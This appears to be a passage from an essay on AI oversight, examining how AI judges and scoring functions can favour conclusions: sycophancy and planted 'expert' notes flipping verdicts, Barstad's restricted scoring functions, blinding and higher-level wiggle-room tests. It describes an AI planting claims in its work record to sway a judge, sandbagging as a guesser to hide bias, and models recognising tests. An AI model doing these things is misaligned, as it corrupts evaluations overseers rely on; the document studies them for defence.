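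Thirty years of flying justified some confidence in the aircraft before anyone began writing the safety case, which was supposed to add a fresh examination. Because its writers were already confident, they examined the aircraft less carefully, and the safety case mostly repeated what they already believed. Anyone who took it as further support was therefore counting the 30 years twice. Having an independent adviser did not prevent this.

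The "safe anyway" finding concerns what the safety case's writers believed, and doesn't establish that they also wanted a particular answer. One failed safety case also doesn't show how often others fail. But this one does show that an evaluation can depend on its expected conclusion without anyone arguing in bad faith. A company whose earlier models had caused no serious harm could make the same assumption about its next release.

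### AI judges and agreement with the user

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma, Tong and colleagues found that people sometimes prefer a well-written answer that agrees with a user's mistake over a correct one. Preference models, also called reward models, sometimes give higher scores to such answers too. An AI trained on these ratings learns to agree with its users. Shapira and colleagues later showed mathematically how training can turn raters' mild preference for agreement into a strong tendency to agree in the AI.

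Training may add to the problem. *Grounded but Not Immune* (Brown, Pahwa et al., 2026) cites earlier findings that sycophancy gets worse as models get larger, and a 2026 report from Apollo Research and OpenAI that "reward-seeking" grew over the course of reinforcement learning. A model that gets better at predicting what its graders reward should also get better at detecting that they reward agreement.

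Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, measured how often agreeing with the user can reverse a judge's verdict. They started with pairs of answers in which people had already chosen the better one. An AI model then rewrote the worse answer to agree with or flatter the user, and removed any agreement or flattery from the better one. In their example, a user believes that 0.11 is larger than 0.9, and the worse answer tells the user they are absolutely correct. The researchers kept the 295 pairs in which another model judged that the better answer was still better.

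In a separate test with 500 pairs, the answers were unchanged, but the judge was told that most people preferred the worse one. For some of the judges, the table gives the share of originally correct verdicts that each change reversed. The last two judges listed are reward models, which score each answer separately and so were not given the second test.

| Judge | Agreement or flattery | Claimed majority |
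|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 8% | 20% |
| o4-mini | 15% | 9% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 40% | 44% |
| Auto-J-13B | 50% | 32% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 11% | – |
| Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-8B-RL-RM-RB2 | 21% | – |

All seven reward models in the study scored between those last two on agreement. Where a model reversed its verdict, training on its scores would favour the worse answer.

Some of these reversals are probably noise. Across all twelve biases that Zhou and colleagues tested, Claude 3.7 Sonnet changed 384 verdicts from right to wrong but also 291 from wrong to right. The biases pushed towards the worse answer, so they don't explain the 291. The figures for GPT-3.5-Turbo were 1,087 and 118, so there is much less doubt that the biases were responsible. Most of these judges were old by late 2026, so the exact rates are weak evidence about current ones.

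A judge that rewards agreement would presumably favour whichever conclusion the user already believes, so it would lean towards "safe" only for a user who thought the model was safe. To measure this, an experimenter would show the judge the same two answers and change only the user's stated belief. Zhou and colleagues changed the answers instead, so a judge may have reacted to the answers' friendly tone as much as to their agreement with the user.

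### Taking sides and rating speeches

AI judges might also have leanings that don't depend on what the user thinks. Radharapu, Revel and colleagues (2025), in *Arbiters of Ambivalence*, collected about 900 questions on which people disagree, from moral dilemmas and political controversies to whether live music is more enjoyable than recorded music. Five models answered the questions themselves, then judged short arguments for the two sides, written by another copy of the same model. The models were fairly neutral in their own answers but much more likely to take a side as judges, even though the instructions allowed a tie.

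A judge may be right to favour one side, since one argument can be better than the other even on a question nobody can settle. To check for a preference that didn't depend on the arguments, Radharapu and colleagues replaced them with bare answers such as "Yes" and "No". GPT-4o gave these very low scores and showed little preference between them. This is evidence against a strong preference for either answer, although a preference would be hard to detect in scores so close to the bottom of the scale.

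When the judges watched two AI models debate, however, they tended to keep their initial view regardless of which models were debating. This is closer to conclusion bias, because the arguments seem to have made little difference to the verdict. It could also reflect a prior belief, and on questions without an agreed answer it is hard to tell how strong a prior is justified.

A judge can agree closely with people and still have this problem. In *Debatable Intelligence*, Sternlicht, Gera and colleagues (2025) asked 23 models to rate 631 debate speeches on 76 topics. Fifteen people had already rated each speech. The stronger models ranked the speeches much as people did but gave lower scores, especially to speeches by older computer systems. For example, Qwen-2.5-72B gave human experts' speeches about 4 out of 5, as people did, but gave GPT-2's speeches about 1.5, almost two points less than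 people did.

Models and people rated each speech as an opening speech in support of its topic, so the scores cannot show whether an equally good speech against the topic would have done as well. Agreement between the models' and people's ratings wouldn't rule out bias either, because both could prefer speeches on the same side, such as those for banning anonymous posts, one of the topics.

### Labels that judges don't mention

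In *The Silent Judge*, Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah (2025) changed only the labels on answers. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash judged 100 pairs of answers to everyday questions and 100 pairs of short stories. A label might attribute an answer to a human, an expert, a language model or an unknown source, or date it to 1950 or 2025. The researchers swapped the labels and compared how often the judge chose the first answer before and after the swap.

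GPT-4o chose the first of two answers to a question 72% of the time when the first was labeled 2025 and the second 1950, and 42% of the time when the labels were swapped. It chose the first answer 62% of the time when that answer was credited to an expert and the second to an unknown source, and 44% of the time when the credits were swapped. Gemini's choices usually shifted less, though on the stories they shifted by 22 points when the labels "human" and "language model" were swapped. In the short reasons they gave for their verdicts, both models cited qualities such as clarity or completeness and never mentioned the labels.

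The labels were arbitrary, but a judge that took them as accurate had some reason to use them, because a recent answer is more likely to be up to date and an expert is more likely to be right. That reason is weaker for stories, and it doesn't explain why the judges didn't mention the labels. No label indicated which conclusion to favour, so the experiment is evidence of a prior belief about sources.

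### A false note to a judge that can check

An obvious remedy is to let the judge examine the evidence directly. Brown and colleagues tested this with four AI judges that could run code, query databases and inspect files after another AI had finished a task. The judges were Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Qwen3-235B and GPT-OSS-120B. The tasks came from five collections and included fixing software, managing databases and checking claims on the web. For every task, the experimenters could check independently whether the AI had succeeded.

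Each judge assessed a task three times, and the majority decided its verdict. The judge then repeated the process with one added sentence, which claimed that a domain expert had already reviewed the work and confidently reached the opposite verdict. The added sentence reversed up to 40% of a judge's correct verdicts, and it reversed some for every judge on every collection. In one case, an AI had moved 200 rows of data into a new database. The judge confirmed that all 200 had arrived and gave the work 0.99. With the added sentence, it confirmed the same 200 rows but deferred to the expert and gave 0.70, which counted as a fail.

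In most of their harmful reversals, the two Claude models checked properly, reached the right conclusion and then overrode it. Three AI models, including Opus itself, compared each judge's work with and without the note, and classed 75% of Opus's harmful reversals and 67% of Sonnet's this way. The open-weight models more often stopped looking early or invented evidence for the new verdict.

The Claude judges also gave in more often on tasks they investigated for longer. The correlation was weak (0.21 for Opus and 0.23 for Sonnet) and may arise because difficult tasks take longer and leave more room for doubt. The correlation was negative for the two open-weight models.

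Some deference to an expert is reasonable. Suppose a judge is 80% sure that the work succeeded, and experts are right 90% of the time. An expert who says the work failed lowers the probability of success to 31%, so the judge should change its verdict. If the judge starts out 95% sure, the same opinion lowers the probability only to 68%, and the judge should keep its verdict. A judge that has counted all 200 rows should be at least 95% sure.

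Sonnet still took some account of the evidence, since the note reversed 30% of its incorrect verdicts but only 18% of its correct ones. Brown and colleagues then added a line warning that earlier reviews might be unreliable, which cut these rates to 12% and 5%. The warning prevented most of the harm but also most of the useful corrections, and they wrote it knowing what kind of note the judge would see.

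They call the effect confirmation bias, but the judge was deferring to a claim, since it had no opinion of its own to confirm. In a related test on Sonnet, notes that asserted something had far more effect than requests to check it. Naming a source without making a claim had about as much effect as filler text of the same length. Even claims with little authority had an effect. A casual remark from someone who admitted to having only skimmed the work overturned about one correct verdict in ten.

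### From deference to conclusion bias

A judge that defers to claimed expert opinion can let someone else's preference affect its scores. Suppose a manager who wants to release a new AI model adds a line to the judge's instructions claiming that an expert has already found the model safe. A judge like those in Brown's experiment would then be more likely to accept arguments that the model is safe. If the manager had wanted a delay and written that an expert had found the model unsafe, the judge would have been less likely to accept the same arguments. The manager and the judge together form a biased scoring function, even though the judge has no stake in the release.

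An AI could try the same trick in its argument to raise its score. Brown and colleagues found that a claim had about half as much effect when they placed it in the record of the AI's work instead of in the judge's instructions. That may still be enough if the AI can try many wordings and keep the one that scores best.

To find out whether a judge also has a preferred conclusion, experimenters have to compare conclusions directly. Brown and colleagues did part of this by comparing notes that claimed failure with notes that claimed success. On four of the five collections, claims of failure overturned more correct verdicts, so the judges were easier to talk into condemning good work than into approving bad work. But the experimenters could test claims of failure only on work that had succeeded and claims of success only on work that had failed, so the difference may just reflect that success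 is easier to doubt. On the fifth collection, where the AI's work often came with passing software tests, the pattern reversed.

Gupta and colleagues' sentences about a model's shutdown or deployment came closer to changing which verdict a judge might prefer, but sentences describing opposite consequences moved the verdicts in the same direction. Mahoney's method would suit AI judges well because, unlike Mahoney's reviewers, an AI judge can rate two versions of a report without remembering the first. An experimenter could write one safety report, swap the labels on its graph so that the same data support "safe" in one copy and "not safe" in the other, and ask the judge to rate only the methods. If one copy consistently scored higher, that would show that the conclusion affects the score. The experimenter would then have to find out whether the judge expected the higher-scoring conclusion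 or preferred it.

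## Keeping the conclusion out of the scoring function's reach

A scoring function cannot favour a conclusion if none of its inputs reveal what the argument concludes. Barstad's main defence against conclusion bias is to build such functions. He wants AI systems to propose them, since an AI may be better than people at recognising when people are easy to fool, but he would let the systems choose only from a limited range of functions.

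### Barstad's restrictions

The broadest restriction is to let an AI propose only functions that it can assemble from a kit of parts, which Barstad calls a function-builder. In the strictest version, people write nearly the whole function and the AI sets a few numbers, such as the penalty for an unclear term. The AI then can't submit itself as the scoring function or add a rule that rewards the word "safe", because the kit has no part for either. But the AI can still choose numbers that help one side. If arguments for releasing a model tend to be shorter than arguments against, a heavy penalty for length favours release.

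Templates restrict the arguments themselves by giving each permitted type of step a fixed wording with a few blanks. Barstad's toy example has blanks for a thing and two categories, so an AI can use it to argue that Socrates is human, all humans are mortal, and Socrates is therefore mortal. Fixed wording leaves less room for slippery phrasing and lets the scoring function receive a template's number instead of its text. Barstad wants few templates, all of them general, because an AI could favour an answer by scoring up or down a template that suited only arguments about one topic.

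The function may also use predicted answers to meta-questions, which make it easy to build a preferred conclusion into the score. Barstad imagines an AI that is trying to make arguments for P = NP win. For every node, its function predicts how reviewers would answer "Is it concluded here that P≠NP?" and subtracts points if they would say yes. Penalizing a single node can be enough. If an argument for P ≠ NP has 200 necessary steps, each 99.95% likely to be correct, with independent errors, its conclusion follows in about 90% of simulated draws. If the penalty cuts the final step to 50%, that figure falls to 45%, while an equally good argument for P = NP stays at 90%. Only the argument for P = NP now scores high, so the function passes the contradiction test.

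Barstad's remedy is a list of approved meta-questions, which would not include this one. But an AI could look for an approved question that has the same effect. The question "Does this step make a claim about all algorithms?" would pick out mostly arguments for P ≠ NP, because a proof of P ≠ NP has to rule out every possible fast algorithm, whereas finding one could be enough to show that P = NP. The question also looks reasonable, since Allender and Williams objected to an unwarranted assumption about all algorithms in the failed proof of 2025.

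People may not be able to write a good enough list of meta-questions, so Barstad would sometimes let the AI add its own. Systems that predict reviewers' answers would first have to vet each new question. For example, they could predict whether reviewers would think it aimed at a narrow topic, or how reviewers would rank it against questions that people had already approved. Barstad's unfinished draft *What if Debate and Factored Cognition had a (mutated) baby?* suggests asking which question seems "not tailored to detect specific conclusions". That would catch the question about P ≠ NP at once, but it would catch the one about all algorithms only if the reviewers knew enough complexity theory to see which side it hurts.

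He would also cap the number of meta-questions, at 40 for example. A function needs general questions to keep its wiggle room low, so a question that only favours one answer takes a slot from a useful one. The question about all algorithms might get past this limit too, because it has some legitimate use.

Each part of the function can also be restricted to the input it needs. The part that scores a single node doesn't need the rest of the network, and may not even need the node's text if it has the template and the predicted answers. The part that combines the node scores doesn't need information about the nodes' subject matter. In his exchange with Wentworth, Barstad proposed the standard that no AI should be able to guess reliably, from the input to any part, which conclusion the network supports.

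That standard limits the bias. Suppose there are equal numbers of equally good arguments for "safe" and "not safe", and let a be how often the best possible guesser can tell from a part's input which kind it came from. If that part can change the score by at most R, it can create an average gap of at most (2a − 1) × R between the two conclusions. With R at 0.3, the gap is at most 0.24 if the guesser is right 90% of the time, and at most 0.06 if it is right 60% of the time. If no guesser can do better than chance, there is no gap. But an AI used as the guesser could guess badly on purpose to protect a hidden bias, which would make the input look safer than it is.

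Finally, Barstad would limit the length of the scoring function's code and the computing power it uses. A short function has no room for a long list of favoured answers, or for an AI capable of working out which answers to favour. The length limit doesn't count the code of the systems that predict reviewers' answers, which are outside the function.

### The leaking bowl

The limit on length supports Barstad's argument that a biased function is harder to make than an honest one. He compares a biased function to a bowl that holds water except on Sunday afternoons, which is harder to make than a bowl that never leaks. His original post gives the example of a program that calculates the area of a square. The programmer knows that testers will try only sides between 3.2 and 4.77, and wants people to believe that a square with sides of 10 has an area of 43. An honest program can multiply the side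 by itself in one line, but a program that gets 10 wrong needs an extra rule. The honest program therefore wins any contest that rewards shorter programs.

A scoring function has to support the right answers on everything the operators can check, including mathematics, safe experiments and the output of programs. A function that does this and still favours one answer on a question they can't check would seem to need the general rules plus an exception. To catch such exceptions, Barstad proposes that the operators reject any function that a rival AI can simplify while changing only a small share of its conclusions.

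However, the biased function can be the shorter one when there are few questions. A list of favoured answers to ten yes-or-no questions takes ten bits, while rules for good argument might take thousands. Barstad's requirement of wide reach addresses this, because a list that covered enough unrelated questions would be longer than the rules.

A scoring function that ignores the argument and scores a conclusion by whether reviewers believe it is harder to deal with. It is about as short as a function can be, has little wiggle room because few people believe both X and not-X, and covers most things people have opinions about. It also does well on checkable questions if the reviewers already know the answers. It fails when the reviewers are wrong, which is when the operators most need help. In Barstad's proposal, reviewers would judge single steps instead, but an AI could get much the same effect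 from an argument that assumes something very close to its conclusion.

The bowl argument is in most trouble when the truth has an exception and the bias doesn't. Compare two rules for judging safety arguments:

- A model that passes its tests will behave the same way after release.
- A model that passes its tests will behave the same way after release, unless it can tell when it is being tested.

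The shorter rule favours the conclusion "safe". It works for every model that can't recognise a test, so it may do well on past cases. It fails for models that can, and the operators can't easily discover this by testing those models. The better scoring function needs an extra "unless" clause. Barstad's check for exceptions would make matters worse, because removing that clause might change only a few conclusions, and a rival AI could use that to get the better function rejected.

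Barstad accepts that rewarding short code doesn't always work and can even produce programs that fit the tested cases too closely. His argument seems strong where the true rule is simple, as with the area of a square, but it is much weaker for predicting how an unfamiliar AI system will behave.

### Blind functions and biased reviewers

These restrictions apply to the function, but much of the judging happens in the answers it receives. For example, two equally good arguments, one for "safe" and one for "not safe", might each have 20 necessary nodes. Sixteen are routine, each with a predicted acceptance of 99%. The other four are disputed premises, such as how much today's tests reveal about behaviour after release. Reviewers who want the release accept such a premise 95% of the time when it supports "safe" and 85% when it supports "not safe". If the function treats acceptance as the chance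 that a node is correct, "safe" scores 0.99¹⁶ × 0.95⁴, or 0.69, and "not safe" scores 0.99¹⁶ × 0.85⁴, or 0.44. The scores differ even though the function has no rule about safety and may have received only template numbers and percentages.

Barstad's guessing standard could easily miss reviewers' bias toward a preferred conclusion. High agreement may mean that a premise was good or that the reviewers liked the conclusion it supported, and an AI that receives only the percentages can't tell which. The draft requires prediction systems to be unbiased, but that doesn't address bias in the reviewers.

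Hiding the larger argument from reviewers works less well for disputed premises than for routine steps, because reviewers can often tell from a disputed premise which side it helps. They can also tell from word choice. "The model passed 98 of its 100 tests" and "The model failed 2 of its 100 tests" report the same result, but a reviewer can guess which one comes from an argument for release. Templates can't prevent this entirely, since an AI still has to fill in the blanks. An AI searching for high scores could learn which words reviewers associate with the conclusion those reviewers prefer.

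Barstad's way of choosing reviewers could add to the problem, because it would favour partisans much as the contradiction test favours biased functions. He would give most weight to people who are hard to convince of contradictory claims, unless they manage it by always answering "I don't know". But someone who accepts every argument for release and rejects every argument against it is also very hard to convince of contradictory claims.

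Barstad's draft also suggests predicting how reviewers would answer under conditions that encourage careful thought. The operators might set a minimum time for each question, remind reviewers of common errors, or even make sure their blood sugar is high. This should reduce careless mistakes. It would reduce bias only if reviewers were equally careful with both sides, but Mahoney's reviewers were much better at spotting an error when they disliked the result.

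Another option is to recruit reviewers with opposite preferences and score each premise by how far the more sceptical group accepts it. If the second group in the example mirrors the first, both arguments score 0.44. This removes the bias, but it may also keep a sound argument from scoring high. The function would then be unable to settle questions that depend on disputed premises.

### Objections to the restrictions

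Two critics questioned the approach in discussions with Barstad on LessWrong. One was Charlie Steiner, who had argued in the series of short posts *Alignment Hot Take Advent Calendar* that training on human approval rewards claims people find convincing and palatable, whether or not they are true. When Barstad offered argument networks as an answer, Steiner's first impression was that the scoring function was "doing a whole lot of work". He compared this to epicycles, the extra circles astronomers once added to models of the planets to keep the Earth at the centre.

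Barstad agreed that a lot would depend on the function and the search for a good one. His defence was that we can predict when people are reliable and when they aren't, so a function can count their agreement only in conditions where they tend to be right. He also guessed at a stronger form of the objection, that anyone able to write a function that separates good arguments from bad ones would have more or less solved alignment already. He disagreed with it and offered to explain why, but did not give his reasons. His defence is plausible where overseers can check how often people are right. For the conceptual questions that worry Carlsmith, overseers would have to assume that people still tend to be right in the same conditions.

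Steiner objected that people's ability to evaluate arguments shouldn't count as a source of ground truth, even in carefully chosen conditions. Barstad asked what the alternative would be, since people also need arguments to interpret tests and observations. He is right about that, but unlike a system that predicts reviewers' approval, a test can produce a result that nobody wanted.

The other critic, Wentworth, doubted that restrictions would help if the people writing them didn't understand the problem. He also asked how a person could tell whether an AI had accurately described the conditions in which people are hard to fool. Barstad replied that the restrictions concern general features, such as length, the number of questions and what each part receives. If the restrictions failed, AIs should be able to find permitted functions that support opposite conclusions.

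This answer works well for the length limit, because someone can count lines of code without understanding alignment, but it works poorly for templates and meta-questions. Someone who doesn't know that models can recognise tests won't notice that the "unless" clause is missing, and someone who knows no complexity theory will see nothing wrong with the question about all algorithms.

### Blinding in science

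Scientists have more experience than AI developers of hiding conclusions from the people who judge them. In a blind analysis, physicists hide the result from themselves until they have settled how to analyse the data, often by having a computer add a secret number to the result. In Fermilab's Muon g−2 experiment, which measures the magnetism of a particle called the muon, people outside the team kept the exact frequency of the experiment's clock secret, so the physicists couldn't calculate the final result. They could still look for errors but couldn't tell whether correcting one moved the result towards the value they expected.

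An argument is much harder to hide than a measurement, which a secret number hides completely. The engineers who counted past failures at half weight could not have worked blind this way, because anyone can see that past failures count against a release.

Journals can hide a result more reliably by judging a study before anyone carries it out. *Perspectives on Machine Learning from Psychology's Reproducibility Crisis* (2021) describes this format, called a Registered Report. The journal accepts or rejects a study based on the value of its question and the rigour of its methods, and publishes accepted papers whatever the results. As *Conditional Equivalence Testing* (2017) points out, researchers must keep strictly to the plan they registered, so they can't change the analysis to get a better result.

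Ordinary publication can distort the evidence badly. *Publication bias and the canonization of false facts* (2016) cites an analysis of 74 antidepressant trials registered with the US Food and Drug Administration. Of 38 positive trials, 37 were published as positive. Of 24 negative trials, 3 were published as negative and 5 as positive after the authors reframed them. A reader of the journals would therefore have found 42 positive reports and 3 negative ones from these 62 trials.

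According to *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (2026), Scheel and colleagues found positive results in 96% of 152 standard psychology papers but only 44% of 71 Registered Reports. Blinding reviewers to the results probably explains only part of this gap. The format also stops authors from leaving negative results unpublished, and researchers may choose it for ideas they are less sure of. The comparison can't separate these causes because studies weren't randomly assigned to the two formats.

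*Does preregistration improve the credibility of research findings?* (2020) objects that publishing more null results doesn't balance the positive ones, because null results are an absence of evidence. This is fair for small studies, though a large study can show that any effect is tiny. Similarly, if a blind scoring function gives a low score to an argument that a model is safe, the overseers have learned that the argument is weak, not that the model is dangerous.

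Overseers could copy the format for arguments that depend on tests. Before anyone ran the tests, reviewers would decide how much a pass and a failure should each count. Reviewers who expected the model to pass might still give a pass too much weight, but they couldn't change the weights after seeing a failure. Purely conceptual arguments have no test result to wait for, so overseers would need another way to hide the conclusion.

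### Judges that fix their evidence first

An AI judge can also commit to its evidence before giving a verdict. Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) tested this in *Faithful or Fabricated?* on five small open-weight models that compared summaries of documents. In most of the tests, one language model had written both summaries as paraphrases of each other, so neither deserved to win. Labels attributed one summary to a language model and the other to an older summarising method.

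Each judge worked under three sets of instructions. The simplest required a verdict and a short explanation. Another required the judge to consider accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency before deciding. Under the strictest, the judge wrote notes on those four criteria with supporting quotations and gave no verdict. It then had to score the summaries from the notes alone and could not change them.

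The judges saw swapped labels and gave a verdict, and then the experimenters revealed the correct labels. The table shows how often the verdict changed.

| Judge | Verdict straight away | Criteria first | Locked notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 85% | 80% | 22% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 78% | 80% | 5% |
| Mistral-7B | 76% | 76% | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 83% | 82% | 18% |
| Zephyr-7B | 82% | 80% | 15% |

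Ties may explain some of the improvement, because a judge that has found no difference between two summaries has little reason to change its verdict when the labels change. Without labels, judges with locked notes called about 82 to 94% of near-identical pairs a tie, while judges that gave an immediate verdict almost never did. But judges that only considered the criteria also called 71 to 84% of unlabelled pairs a tie, and they still changed most of their verdicts when the experimenters revealed the correct labels.

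Considering the criteria without locking the notes sometimes made judges easier to sway. When the experimenters padded one summary with redundant text or gave it a more confident tone, verdicts shifted towards it by 8 to 14 percentage points for these judges, 4 to 11 for judges that gave a verdict straight away, and at most 2 for judges with locked notes. Tapwal and colleagues suggest that judges gave a confident tone too much credit under criteria such as fluency. Barstad's meta-questions could have the same problem, since a question about clarity could also reward a confident style.

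The experiment covered only summaries, and its results have no confidence intervals. Puzzlingly, when the labels were swapped, judges that gave an immediate verdict hardly moved towards the summary that the labels favoured, so the labels may not have been the only influence on their verdicts. The labels concerned who wrote a summary, so the experiment can't show how well locked notes prevent a preference for a conclusion.

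Locking the notes doesn't make a judge blind to the conclusion either. These judges could read the labels while they wrote, so a biased judge could have picked quotations to suit the labels, like Yudkowsky's clever arguer. The method should help more with judges that override their own sound conclusions than with judges that gather poor evidence to begin with. In Brown and colleagues' experiment, the Claude models overrode sound conclusions, while the open-weight models more often gathered poor evidence. Where possible, a judge should write its notes before it learns the conclusion.

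### Proof checkers

A proof checker such as Lean takes Barstad's restrictions about as far as they can go. It accepts only steps that follow a small set of logical rules, a fairly small core program does the checking, and nobody has to predict what reviewers think. The conclusion isn't hidden from Lean, which has to check that the proof reaches it, but a mathematician who hopes that P ≠ NP can't make Lean stricter with a proof that P = NP. As long as the rules and assumptions are consistent, nobody can prove both X and not-X. However, a proof checker can handle only claims that someone has written in its formal language.

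Barstad suggests that reviewers could approve general rules of inference and let a computer apply them, so that nobody has to judge every step. This would weaken the effect of a reviewer's preference, because a rule approved to help one conclusion could also be used to argue for the other. Barstad is agnostic about how far proofs built this way can extend beyond mathematics.

Lean doesn't check whether a formal statement means what people intended. For example, Lean's natural numbers have no negatives, so subtracting 5 from 3 gives 0. Suppose a company limits how often a model may use a sensitive system and wants proof that the model stays within the limit. An AI writes this as "uses allowed minus uses made is at least 0". In ordinary arithmetic, that is true only if the model stays within the limit, but with Lean's natural numbers it is true even if the model exceeds it. The proof would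 be valid, and Lean would accept it, but it wouldn't show that the model stays within the limit.

A proof can also start from a doubtful premise. Lean can confirm that "safe" follows from the assumption that tests predict behaviour after release, and it can list the assumptions a proof relies on. People still have to decide whether to believe those assumptions, and their preferences can affect that decision.

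Unlike 3-SAT, "safe" has no definition that everyone accepts, so a company could choose one that its model happens to meet. If there are five reasonable definitions and an unsafe model has an independent 20% chance of meeting each, it has a 67% chance of meeting at least one. The company could avoid this by choosing a definition before anyone knows which ones the model meets, as in a Registered Report. People with no stake in the release could also check the definition, but they would need to understand the subject well enough to notice what it leaves out.

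## Testing whether a scoring function could have been steered

Restrictions on a scoring function can fail without anyone noticing, because the people who write them may not see which side a rule helps. Barstad also wants to test whether the restrictions leave room for bias. He would ask AI systems to try to bias the function toward each side while obeying the restrictions.

### The higher-level test

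The basic contradiction test looks for conflicting arguments that both score high under one function. Higher-level wiggle room is the possibility that two functions allowed by the same restrictions support contradictory conclusions, even though neither function contradicts itself. To look for it on a claim P, the operators:

1. fix the restrictions that every scoring function must obey;
2. ask an AI for a permitted function with little wiggle room, and for an argument for P that scores high under it;
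3. ask for another permitted function with little wiggle room, and for an argument for not-P that scores high under that one.

If the AI can get a high score for P under one permitted function and a high score for not-P under another, whoever picks the function can pick the answer. In symbols, the restrictions leave higher-level wiggle room on P if they permit functions f and g, each consistent by itself, with M_f(P) and M_g(not-P) both at least t. M_f(P) is the best score for P under f, and t is the threshold for a high score, as before.

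Suppose the restrictions let an AI choose how much weight to give different kinds of evidence about a new model, and t is 0.90. The AI can build four functions:

| Function | Best argument for "safe" | Best argument for "not safe" | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past failures count half | 0.94 | 0.78 | Supports "safe" |
| Passed tests count half | 0.80 | 0.93 | Supports "not safe" |
| Both count fully | 0.92 | 0.91 | Contradicts itself and drops out |
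| Only claims about code count | 0.45 | 0.40 | Supports neither |

The AI can argue for "safe" using the function that discounts failures, and for "not safe" using the function that discounts passes. Both functions pass the basic test, but together they show that the choice of weights decides the answer. The operators still don't know which answer is right, but they know not to rely on either function.

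Now suppose the company adds a rule that no function may discount passed tests, because recent evidence is the most relevant. This removes the only function that supported "not safe", though the rule sounds sensible. The AI can no longer find two functions that conflict, so the operators find no higher-level wiggle room, even though the function that discounts failures still favours release.

For cases like this, Barstad would have the operators test the restrictions themselves. They would vary the length limit or the list of approved questions, for instance, and see whether the supported conclusions change. They could find that support for "not safe" depends on whether the rules ban discounting passed tests, but only if they thought to vary that rule.

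### AI analysts with opposite beliefs

Nobody has run this test on argument networks, but two teams have done something similar with data analysis, where many methods are acceptable and the choice of method can decide the result. Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, gave AI agents the same data and question but opposite beliefs, for example that immigration strengthens or weakens public support for the welfare state. They told every agent to analyse the data rigorously and didn't ask for a particular result. Each agent fitted 100 statistical models over ten rounds and reported one.

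The agents' results leaned towards their assigned beliefs on all four questions they studied. An AI reviewer found no major error in 137 of the 160 reports, and it passed the two sides at similar rates. Human experts checked 40 of the reports, with three experts on each, and 31 passed by a majority. On immigration, 4,392 of the models that the agents tried passed review, and 71% of those gave a negative effect. Analyses that measured how many immigrants already lived in a country tended to give negative effects, while those that measured new arrivals tended to give positive ones. Reviewers who saw only one of these analyses would have had little reason to object.

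*Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (Bertran, Fogliato and Wu, 2026) gave its AI analysts less freedom by fixing the exact quantity to estimate, and an AI auditor rejected a third of the 4,946 analyses. Even so, analysts encouraged to hunt for supporting results were 34 to 66 percentage points more likely to back the hypothesis than analysts told it was implausible, depending on the dataset. The auditor caught some of the hunting, rejecting 57% of the analyses from the most strongly encouraged group and 23% from the neutral one. Just telling analysts that the hypothesis was plausible or implausible made a modest difference. That is less alarming than Miao's result, perhaps because Miao's agents had to try 100 models before choosing one.

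Miao and colleagues also define a finer measure than whether a conflicting pair exists. Their m-value is twice the share of acceptable analyses whose results are at least as extreme in the same direction as the reported one. Of the analyses that human researchers had reported on the immigration question, 13.5% had an m-value below 0.05, compared with the 5% expected if researchers picked acceptable analyses at random.

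Overseers could similarly sample 1,000 permitted scoring functions and count how many support each answer. Splits of 980 to 20 and 500 to 500 would both show higher-level wiggle room, but the even split gives whoever chooses the function far more influence over the answer. The majority could still be wrong if most permitted functions don't account for the possibility that a model recognises when it is being tested, in which case the better functions may be among the 20.

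### What agreement would show

If the restrictions work, Barstad expects the permitted functions to converge, meaning they support the same conclusions. He expects convergence to increase as the restrictions get stricter, and to be greatest under the restrictions people trust most. He also expects functions that are right about everything the operators can check to agree about what the operators cannot check.

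Some of this convergence would happen even if the restrictions were useless. Adding a restriction can only remove functions, so it can remove contradictions but never create them. If nine of ten permitted functions support "safe" and one supports "not safe", removing five at random leaves perfect agreement half the time. Convergence is evidence that a restriction works only if the restriction produces more agreement than an arbitrary rule that removes the same number of functions.

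The permitted functions could also agree because they share a bias. Barstad thinks this is unlikely because the restrictions would have to block both honest functions and functions biased the other way while letting one particular bias through. His argument is persuasive if mistakes in the restrictions are unrelated to one another. But if everyone who writes the restrictions, and every reviewer whose answers the functions use, works for a company that wants the release, their mistakes would tend to favour the same side, which makes the argument less persuasive.

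Even a small chance of shared bias limits how strong the evidence from agreement can be. Suppose there is a 20% chance that all the permitted functions would support "safe" whatever the facts. They would then agree on "safe" at least 20% of the time when the model is unsafe, so the likelihood ratio of their agreement cannot exceed 1/0.2, or 5. Overseers who started out 50% confident that the model is safe should not go above 83%, however many functions agree. To reach 99%, they would have to put the chance of shared bias at about 1% or less.

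AI judges do share many of their errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured this with ten judges, made by giving five open-weight models two kinds of prompt each. The correlation between two judges' errors averaged 0.21. They convert this into an equivalent number of independent judges with the formula

n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ),

where n is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation. Ten judges came out as worth about 3.5. As n grows, the formula approaches 1/ρ, so adding more judges of the same kind soon stops helping.

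Better judges were not more independent. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91 to 93% of the time on one set of comparisons, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. They made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. With errors this correlated, three judges provide about as much evidence as 1.4 independent ones.

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families judge 1,000 pairs of statements, deciding whether one statement followed from the other. This task is close to reviewing a node in an argument network. The nine models were together equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. They agreed unanimously on 319 pairs and were wrong on 29 of them, whereas independent judges of the same ability would almost never have been unanimously wrong. The correct answer was whatever most of 100 people had chosen,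 and people disagreed about many of the pairs, so some of the 29 may be open to dispute. More sophisticated ways of combining the votes recovered at most 11% of the accuracy lost to shared errors.

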